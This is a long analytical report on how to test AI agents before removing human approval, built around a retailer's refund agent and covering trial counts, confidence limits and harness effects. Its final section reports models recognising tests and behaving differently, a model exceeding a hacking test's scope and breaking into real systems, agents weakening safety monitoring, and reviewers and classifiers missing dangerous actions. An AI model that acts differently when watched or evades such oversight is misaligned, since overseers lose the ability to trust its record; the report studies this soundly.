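If the harness matters more than the model, an owner could learn more from testing the whole agent than from the model's score. The most dramatic figures for that claim come from *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026). Bousetouane ran three models through 10,000 turns of conversation in finance and healthcare, half with a basic set-up and half with an engineered one that had clearer instructions, better reference material, stricter tool definitions and more guardrails.

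| Model | Defective turns, basic set-up | Defective turns, engineered set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B ("weak") | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B ("mid") | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick ("strong") | 48.98% | 0.84% |

The middle model's defects fell from 830 in 1,667 turns to 9. Switching from the middle model to the strong one made almost no difference.

These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because of how the study produced and scored its cases. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, and the company's test software designed the cases to make agents fail. He cautions that the defect rates aren't expected failure rates in production. A small language model on a local computer did most of the scoring, with a larger model as a fallback. The paper doesn't report how often the fallback was used, or compare the scores with human judgments.

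The basic set-up was also deliberately poor, with weak instructions and loosely defined tools. A company that had done any serious work on its agent would start with a better one. The engineered version changed everything at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Its guardrails may also have covered the same kinds of failure that the traps were built to provoke. Conversations averaged ten turns, so nine defective turns could have spoiled up to 5% of the conversations.

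The similar results for the middle and strong models don't show that capability stops mattering. Bousetouane assigned the labels by model class and generation, not by measured ability, so the two may have been about equally good. All three models are now old. The weak model failed more than half its turns even in the better set-up, which is a reason to look at the model first.

The paper uses the results to argue that capability alone doesn't make an agent ready for release. It proposes an index that combines behaviour under test with ratings of the agent's context, legal compliance and governance. Across 12 combinations of model, set-up and industry, the index scored 0.98 out of 1 at separating the eight that failed a second round of traps from the four that passed. The paper gives 0.80 for the behaviour test alone. But in its list of results, every combination that failed had scored about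 52 or less on the behaviour test, and every one that passed had scored 96 or more. The behaviour test therefore separated them perfectly, which is at least as good as the full index. This seems to support testing the model and harness together, though both rounds used traps from the same software.

A more careful experiment found a much smaller effect from one part of the harness. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents either a written plan for each retail task in τ²-bench or the same number of words shuffled from the shop's policy. Across 265 matched pairs of runs with four models, the real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). Someone wrote those plans by hand, and there is no record of what that person knew about the answers. A retailer can't write a plan for every customer in advance, so it may gain less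 than seven points from this kind of help.

### Testing whether scores predict anything

A benchmark could be trusted more if its results held up on other tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, June 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on a test and their ranks on tasks outside it. It suggests three increasingly hard checks: tasks held back from the same benchmark, a different category of task, and the same tasks reworded or padded with irrelevant details.

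Patel and colleagues take their main evidence from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 entries. For carrying out the plans, it was −0.13 among 13 entries, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. They treat the second figure as only suggestive. The planning result is more encouraging for benchmarks than the paper's argument implies. Average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks, but the order of the teams stayed largely the same. The rankings might have matched more closely with fewer ties, since the 20 teams had only eight different public scores.

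A correlation describes a whole ranking, so they also need a way to score each agent. Their formula is

PV = α × (average score) − β × (variation in rank across the checks) − γ × (spread of scores across tasks).

An agent ranks well if it scores highly, keeps its rank when the tasks change, and performs evenly. This would help an owner choose between an excellent but erratic agent and a slightly weaker one that performs consistently. But the ranking depends on the weights α, β and γ, which the researchers haven't set, and they haven't run the experiment that would test the proposal. Their supporting evidence comes from a single industry, much of it from unpublished project reports. They also have no data linking the rankings to real outcomes, such as how often an operator overrules the agent. Predicting results on another part of the same benchmark is a much easier standard to meet than Cronbach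 and Meehl's, which concerned results outside the test.

Adding more tests to a general score may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict whether an agent would succeed on a given retail task from the model's score on a 24-item benchmark and three measures of the task's complexity. They then added probes of the model's planning, failure detection and tool coordination. They fitted the predictor on five models and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six.

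The probes barely improved the predictions. R² rose from 0.152 to 0.154, and the chance that a successful run received a higher prediction than a failed one rose from 73.4% to 74.4%. Estimating the same three abilities from the agents' earlier runs, instead of from the probes, made the predictions worse, with an R² of 0.083.

This modestly supports relying on one general score, since the extra tests cost money and added almost nothing. But six models is a very small sample, and two of the three probes were poor measures. The tool-coordination probe had a reliability of 0.349, where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of the failure-detection probe varied widely depending on how the researchers split its questions. Better probes might still add something.

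The same study includes a small comparison of six models' benchmark scores with their success on longer work, which shows that a general score is useful but limited. For five of the models, the ranking by benchmark score almost exactly matched the ranking by success. GLM-4-Flash had the lowest benchmark score, 71%, and succeeded on 4% of its retail runs without extra help. The corresponding figures were 79% and 6% for Qwen-Turbo, 88% and 44% for GLM-4-Air, and 96% and about 65% for the two DeepSeek models. The sixth model, Claude Haiku, had a perfect benchmark score but failed all of its few retail runs. An owner who chose by score alone would have picked Claude Haiku, though trying it on a few refunds would have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

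A retailer can run its own version of the missing experiment while staff still handle every request. Suppose four models have general scores of 150, 158, 166 and 174, and the owner has each of them decide the same 400 saved refund requests without issuing any refunds. They make 36, 20, 12 and 14 errors. The general score separates the weak models from the strong ones well, and the highest-scoring model would have been a decent choice. But the best two have error rates of 3% and 3.5%, so neither meets the standard of one error in 40, or 2.5%. The owner also can't tell which of them is better, because a difference of two errors in 400 could easily be chance.

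## How many trials does wider autonomy require?

While staff approve refunds, an agent can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. If it gets 8% of 1,000 refunds wrong and staff catch nine mistakes in ten, eight customers receive a wrong payment, compared with 80 without the approval step. The owner therefore needs a much lower error rate before dropping the step, and showing that an error rate is low takes many trials.

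An agent's average score doesn't determine how much human review it needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records, with a person taking over whenever the agent's stated confidence was too low. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% reviewed, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. The comparison depends on an assumption about how often the reviewers are right.

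### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails at an unknown rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5% for some value of p, the owner can rule out that value with 95% confidence after seeing a clean record. The highest rate left comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, which gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

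*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use the short version for samples of more than 30 patients.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the first row to criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Their company sells software that decides when an agent needs approval, but the arithmetic is sound. They also warn against reading the 25.9% as the chance that the next action fails. That chance is one in 12, or about 8%, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand.

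A gate can allow some errors if the test is larger. For the retailer's standard of one error in 40, the owner needs 119 trials with no errors, 188 with one, or 250 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives smaller numbers (45, 77 and 105) for a looser error limit of 5% and 90% confidence.

The clean test needs the fewest trials of these, but a good agent will often fail it. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has a 30% chance of completing 119 trials without an error. To have a better than 90% chance of passing, it needs a test of about 680 cases that allows up to ten errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a promotion decision requires a power analysis, which calculates how likely the test is to give the right answer.

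The owner also has to choose the size of the test in advance. If the owner extends a 119-case test to 188 cases after one error, and to 250 after a second, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 2.5% has about a 9% chance of passing at some point, rather than 5%.

Restarting the count after every error makes this problem worse. Taneja and Weber's design does this, and they calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to get 59 clean ones in a row. They present this as the staff time required, but restarting also means that an agent right at the limit will always pass eventually. An agent with a 1% failure rate needs only about 81 approvals, so the rule takes less staff time for good agents than they suggest and is too lenient towards bad ones. An owner who uses it should limit how many times an agent can start again.

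### Succeeding every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, eight in a row succeed 0.9^8 = 43% of the time. To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task n times, count the successes c, and average this quantity over all tasks:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For a task with nine successes in ten trials, the estimate for k = 2 is 36/45, or 80%.

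In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 runs, a measure called pass^20. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Most of its failures must therefore come from particular tasks, which a company might be able to identify and leave to staff. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but had a pass^20 of only 17.6%, because its failures are more scattered across tasks.

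A shop rarely gets the same request 20 times, so its gate should use the error rate rather than pass^k. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of the shop's requests and always fails on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of success on every request. The first has a pass^8 of 90% and the second has a pass^8 of 43%. But if eight customers arrive with randomly chosen requests, the chance that all eight get the right result is 43% with either agent, and the expected number of wrong payments is also the same. The owner can still use pass^k, like outcome consistency, to judge whether failures are predictable enough to send those requests to staff.

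An agent can also consistently fail at one kind of decision. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash got all three attempts right on 31% of the tasks labelled "go", but failed all three attempts on each of the 18 tasks labelled "divert". A single gate for both categories would mix two very different error rates.

All these counts depend on someone noticing the failures. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs made valid changes to the records and ended without an error, so an owner who counts only error messages or complaints would miss them.

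### Errors over many steps

A high success rate per step can still mean a low success rate for the whole job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent can't correct them, a 100-step job succeeds only 0.99^100 = 37% of the time. A refund takes far fewer steps, but even a six-step refund would succeed only 94% of the time. To meet the standard of one error in 40 refunds, each of the six steps would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

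An agent that repairs its own errors can succeed much more often. If it notices and repairs nine in ten, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%. If it repairs half of them, the success rate is 61%.

Agents seem more likely to recover from a mistake when they are told they have made one. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, though often after a lot of trial and error. They had more trouble with long preparations when no error message prompted them. A refund agent would probably notice a rejected payment more readily than a payment to a different customer with the same name.

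*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover, because a run that recovered fully would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The labels also came from a language model. The study is more useful for deciding where to put checks. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault was in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

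Errors aren't independent either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. It classifies 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks as resembling this pattern, though it notes that such judgments are subjective. *LEAD* (2026) warns against running every step in isolation to avoid the problem, because a step with no memory of the others can't correct their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law, because long runs often either go well or go badly wrong. An owner should therefore measure success on whole refunds and use the single-step calculation only as a rough warning.

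### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose the owner writes 20 refund cases and runs each one 50 times without an error. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the agent always does the same thing on the same case, the owner has learned about only 20 cases, and at the same confidence level the agent could still fail on up to 13.9% of customer requests.

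Keller and colleagues make this distinction in NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the test's own items. Generalized accuracy is the success rate on all the potential items like them. With m tasks and r repeats of each, the uncertainty about the second, as a variance, is roughly

B/m + W/(m × r),

where B is the variation between tasks and W is the variation between repeated runs of one task. More repeats shrink only the second term. In the example, the formula gives B/20 + W/1,000, so further repeats would hardly help unless the agent's results varied a lot from run to run.

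To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for one agent is

log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = a + b_j,

where p_j is the agent's chance of succeeding on task j, a is its overall ability, and b_j is how much easier or harder than average the task is. The method treats the tasks in the test as a sample from a larger population whose values of b follow a bell curve. It estimates the width of that curve from the results, then averages the agent's chance of success over the whole curve, including tasks that nobody wrote.

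The document applies this to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model's estimates were similar to simple averages and had narrower margins of error, but they required more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. The method can also show what kind of data is missing. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, but results varied more between questions in one set and more between repeated runs in the other. An owner would want more test cases in the first situation and more repeated runs in the second.

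Mixed models don't help when a test has no failures, because they can't estimate the spread in difficulty without any. They also can't fill gaps in coverage. If every test case is a polite customer with a receipt, the results generalize only to other polite customers with receipts.

Developers' reports can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared results at or near zero published by AI developers. OpenAI's covered repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A reported 0% without the number of trials doesn't even establish that there were no failures, since it may be a rounded figure.

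### A gate for small refunds and one for large

The owner can set each gate by comparing the cost of a staff check with the loss from a wrong refund. The agent saves money if its error rate is below

cost of a check / (average wrong payment × share of the money not recovered).

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Small refunds | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to $100 | $100 to $1,000 |
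| Number per month | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average wrong payment | $50 | $500 |
| Share of the money recovered | 20% | 20% |
| Average loss per error | $40 | $400 |
| Cost of a staff check | $1 | $1 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Clean trials needed | 119 | 1,197 |
| Time to collect them | About 4 days | About 2 years |

The gate for small refunds is easy to test, but the one for large refunds is hardly worth testing. Testing it would take two years of work to save at most $50 a month in staff checks, and the retailer would probably have changed the model by then. The owner should keep the approval step for large refunds.

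Making mistakes easier to reverse would help more than collecting more trials. Suppose the harness holds each large refund until the warehouse scans the returned item, and this saves 75% of the money the shop would otherwise lose to wrong refunds. The average loss falls to $125, the acceptable error rate rises to 0.8%, and 373 clean trials are enough.

A small error rate can still cause a large total loss when volume is high. At a 2.5% error rate, 1,000 small refunds a month include 25 errors, which cost $1,000, the same as the checks. If the owner can afford to lose only $500 a month, the highest acceptable error rate is 1.25%, and showing that the agent meets it takes 239 trials without an error.

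Rules of thumb can be far from such limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces one proposed threshold, that staff should approve about 95% of an agent's proposals unchanged, to a practitioner's article that reports no measurements to support it. For small refunds, a 95% threshold would allow twice as many errors as the shop can accept.

Chatrath and colleagues would pass the agent only if the confidence limit, not just the average, meets the target on the hidden cases. If the agent fails and the owner rewrites its instructions, the next test needs new cases.

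Requiring 95% confidence may be too cautious for small refunds. In the propose stage, staff corrected four of the agent's 300 recommendations on simple returns. At 95% confidence, its error rate could be as high as 3%, so it fails the gate. But the most likely rate is 1.3%, at which dropping the checks would save about $470 a month. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that 95% limits can lead to poor decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known. Even when nothing is known, the number of trials required depends on the starting assumption. If all error rates are assumed equally likely, 39 trials without an error bring the expected rate below 2.5%. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, requires only 20.

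The most likely rate seems a reasonable basis for small refunds, because relying on a wrong estimate for a month would cost little and the owner will keep tracking the results. The stricter limit suits large refunds and payments that the shop can't recover.

Taneja and Weber go further for severe or irreversible actions. Their system always requires approval for 13 of 33 classes of action, including deleting a repository, no matter how good the agent's record is, because a clean record doesn't make such an action reversible.

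### What the count can miss

The formulas treat each trial as an independent draw from the requests the agent will meet. A hundred refunds from one quiet afternoon don't meet this assumption, because the payment system was working for all of them and some may come from the same regular customers. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where trials share equipment and operators. Chatrath and colleagues would group related cases by customer or site and count the groups. The owner can also spread the trials over several weeks, but they still won't cover later conditions such as next year's Christmas rush.

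People who want to cheat the shop choose their requests deliberately. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent pay without a receipt, honest customers will almost never use it, but a fraudster who finds it will use it every time. Fraudsters can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses what tests of single steps imply about a long series of attempts. The paper is about agents attempting dangerous tasks, but the calculation also applies to a fraudster's repeated attempts.

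Suppose a fraud has four steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 1% of the time, and the fraudster makes 100 attempts in total. The chance of completing the fraud is about 1.8% if the fraudster keeps their progress after a failure, but about one in a million if every failure sends them back to the first step. The retailer can therefore reduce the risk by having the harness end the conversation and discard its contents after a failed identity check. The calculation assumes that no step becomes easier than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier, and the test can't confirm that.

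Rare disasters are the most serious problem for a gate based on counting trials. A fault that emptied a $50,000 account in one refund out of 10,000 would cost an average of $5 per refund, five times as much as a staff check, yet 3,000 trials would have a 74% chance of missing it. More trials are a poor remedy, since the $2,000 daily limit on payments, if it holds, would cut the fault's average cost to $0.20 per refund even if nobody had found it.

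Targeted tests can cover the rare cases that people already know about. The owner can write 119 different fraudulent requests. If the agent handles them all correctly, the owner can conclude that it fails on fewer than 2.5% of frauds like those. But a fraudster may invent a kind of fraud that the tests don't cover.

Staff also have to keep counting errors after the agent passes. If they check a random 100 small refunds a month and find no errors in a year, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 0.25%, as long as the model and the work have stayed the same. The owner might treat four or more errors in a month's sample as a warning. An agent with a 1% error rate would set off a false warning in about 2% of months, while one whose error rate had risen to 5% would set off a warning in about 74%. After a warning, staff could check the larger second sample before the owner restores approval.

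*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes demoting an agent automatically when its rate of corrections gets too high, but notes that a low rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. The owner can test for this by adding a few known mistakes to the sample each month and counting how many the reviewers find.

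## Does behaviour under test or supervision carry over to unsupervised work?

Suppose the refund agent passes the owner's tests, and staff then approve 119 of its simple returns in a row. The owner drops the approval step, assuming the agent will act the same way without it. Matched tests and staged autonomy both depend on this assumption, and more trials of the same kind can't check it, because they all take place before the owner drops the step.

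Good behaviour under test or supervision may not carry over to unsupervised work, for three reasons. The agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Its training may have shaped its behaviour only in situations that resemble the test. Or the staff who supervised it may have corrected or overlooked its mistakes, making its record look better than its actual performance.

Ordinary errors probably carry over fairly well from tests to unsupervised work. An agent that misreads a 30-day limit will misread it whether or not anyone is watching. Narrow training and the agent recognising that it is being tested matter more for actions it could take but shouldn't, such as using a password it happens to find.

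### Recognising a test

The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to read the model's output, because some models write that a scenario looks like a test. Willison (2025) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. Anthropic withheld the full results of three sets of scenarios, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often written that it recognised them. The scenarios within each set were very similar, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised many of them without mentioning it.

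Evaluators look for awareness of testing that a model doesn't put in writing by checking its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works, for patterns associated with being tested. Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* how Anthropic looked for these patterns in Claude Mythos Preview, then studied the effect of suppressing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the same system card, reports that the model showed internal signs of awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, and breaks the results down by turn.

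| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written signs only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and written signs | 0.3% |

Reading the text alone would have found test awareness in 1.1% of turns, compared with 7.6% using both methods. But the internal method found clear signs in only about a quarter of the turns where the model had written that it might be in a test. It may therefore miss a good deal of awareness, unless some of those remarks didn't reflect real awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

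Suppose an agent recognises 29% of tests and always behaves well in those. If the recognised tests are spread evenly across types of test, the effect is small. 300 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 213 unrecognised ones, which raises the upper limit on the agent's failure rate from 1.0% to 1.4%. But recognition is unlikely to be that even. If the agent spots a planted password every time, 300 clean trials with planted passwords provide no evidence of what it would do with a real one.

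The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of one group of training episodes, which were coding tasks that gave the model a strong opportunity to game the grader. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code. A refund agent that behaved the same way might write more careful messages to customers when it was aware of being graded, but refund the same amounts.

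In other cases, nobody knows whether good behaviour in a test will carry over to unsupervised work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because the newer models were better trained or because they recognised the test. Either could explain the test result, but only better training would be a reason to expect good behaviour in unsupervised work.

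Believing that it is being tested might also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the open internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. A retailer could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale by copying test instructions that say the customers are simulated into its live shop.

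### Training that fits the test

Developers use alignment training to make a model act as they intend. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of this training consisted of conversations without tool use. That had worked for chatbots, but the models behaved badly in some tests where they acted as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to fix this.

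The main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses brought it down to about 1%.

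The researchers then trained a model on text in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of test-like cases. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

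The broader subject matter did little by itself to reduce misbehaviour. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The experiments used older models and fictional dilemmas, so the percentages don't predict how often a current agent would misbehave in a shop.

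Anthropic had used cases like the blackmail test to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the same two that the Haiku system card describes as openly recognising such scenarios. The training may have taught them what these tests look like as well as how to behave in them, though two models are too few to show that. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

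A small change of setting can also affect behaviour. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Retailers often give their agents custom names, so the owner should test the agent under the name it will use with customers.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads Anthropic's work on understanding what happens inside its models, so this is a concession against the company's own interest.

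In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But existing benchmarks could already measure these failures, and a business's worst problem may be one that nobody has written a test for.

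Passing a test also doesn't show why a model passed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Similarly, two refund agents might both refuse a late return, one because it follows the shop's policy and the other because it refuses anything unusual. Only the first would grant an unusual request that the policy allows.

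In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly complains that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught models to do well on developers' alignment benchmarks. A retailer can partly avoid this problem by varying the kind of temptation in its tests as well as the wording. If staff have adjusted the agent's instructions until it leaves planted passwords alone, the final test might have a customer offer the agent an excuse to skip the identity check.

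### What a record of approvals is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and that the constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which may mean they read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To find out how well people review, someone has to show them requests they should reject.

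In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request on each tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

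The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own systems might do better. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission requests. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. A shop clerk, who sees a customer's name and an amount of money, may spot a bad refund more easily than a programmer spots a bad command. Even so, 13.6% is so low that an owner shouldn't assume, without checking, that staff are catching most mistakes.

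A clean record is stronger evidence of reliability when the catch rate is higher. This table shows the chance that an agent gets the 119 approvals in a row needed to pass the gate for small refunds. It assumes that staff never reject a correct payment.

| Agent's true error rate | Staff catch every error | Staff catch 13.6% | Staff catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.005% | 27% | 62% |
| 1% | 30% | 85% | 94% |

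The bad agent has almost no chance of passing if reviewers catch every error, but it will probably pass if they catch only 5%, and the owner will then have little idea which agent the shop has. If staff catch 13.6% of errors, the owner needs 880 clean approvals to rule out an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 119 if staff catch every error. The owner can measure the catch rate by planting mistakes, as in the monthly samples.

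Careful supervisors can distort the record too. If a clerk tells the agent that it has the wrong Mrs Jones before it proposes a payment, the payment is correct and the log shows an approval, but the agent would not have had that help working alone. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often, so a session's success is partly due to their interruptions. The owner should count every hint or interruption that changed the result as an error by the agent.

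An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it does make mistakes. In Anthropic's first published tests of its classifier for this job, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. The company says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

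Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concludes from the approval figures that companies should rely more on fixed limits in the surrounding software. One such limit, the retailer's $2,000 daily limit, works equally well whether or not the clerk is paying attention.

### Low risk because of limited ability

An agent's good record may also reflect what it was unable to do. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

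The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

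If an agent is low-risk only because its ability is limited, it may not stay low-risk after the next upgrade. Suppose an agent tries to use a forbidden password in 2% of long sessions and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, so it does harm in one session out of 5,000. A more capable model that tried just as often might succeed half the time and do harm in one session out of 100. An owner who recorded only harm would have seen almost no sign of this risk before the upgrade, but would have had plenty of warning from logging failed attempts too.

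Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, so evaluators may also find it harder to tell when a model has become capable of harm. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

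As models become more capable, the case for low risk has to rest more on evidence that a model won't try to do harm, or that someone will stop it if it tries. Both are harder to establish than a lack of ability. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Narrowing the gap

People who are more optimistic about testing and supervision can grant all of this and reply that evaluators can measure and reduce the gap between test and use. They can make tests more realistic, check samples of real work, and let outsiders see what the developer sees.

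There is some evidence that behaviour in realistic tests carries over to unsupervised work. In most of the Claude Mythos Preview transcripts, the internal method found no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Partly on this basis, Anthropic claimed in April to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaved in unusual situations. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators will therefore have to rely more on activations, which most companies that deploy an agent can't inspect.

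The retailer has a simpler option, because it can experiment with real customers. The harness could send a random half of small refunds to staff for approval and pay the rest at once, without telling the agent which is which. Staff would later audit all of them, counting errors in what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. If the agent can't tell the two groups apart, their error rates will almost inevitably be about the same, so it would be more revealing to add a third group in which the agent's instructions say that nobody will review the payment. With 1,000 refunds in each group, 30 errors against 10 would be a clear warning, but with 100 in each, 3 against 1 could easily be chance.

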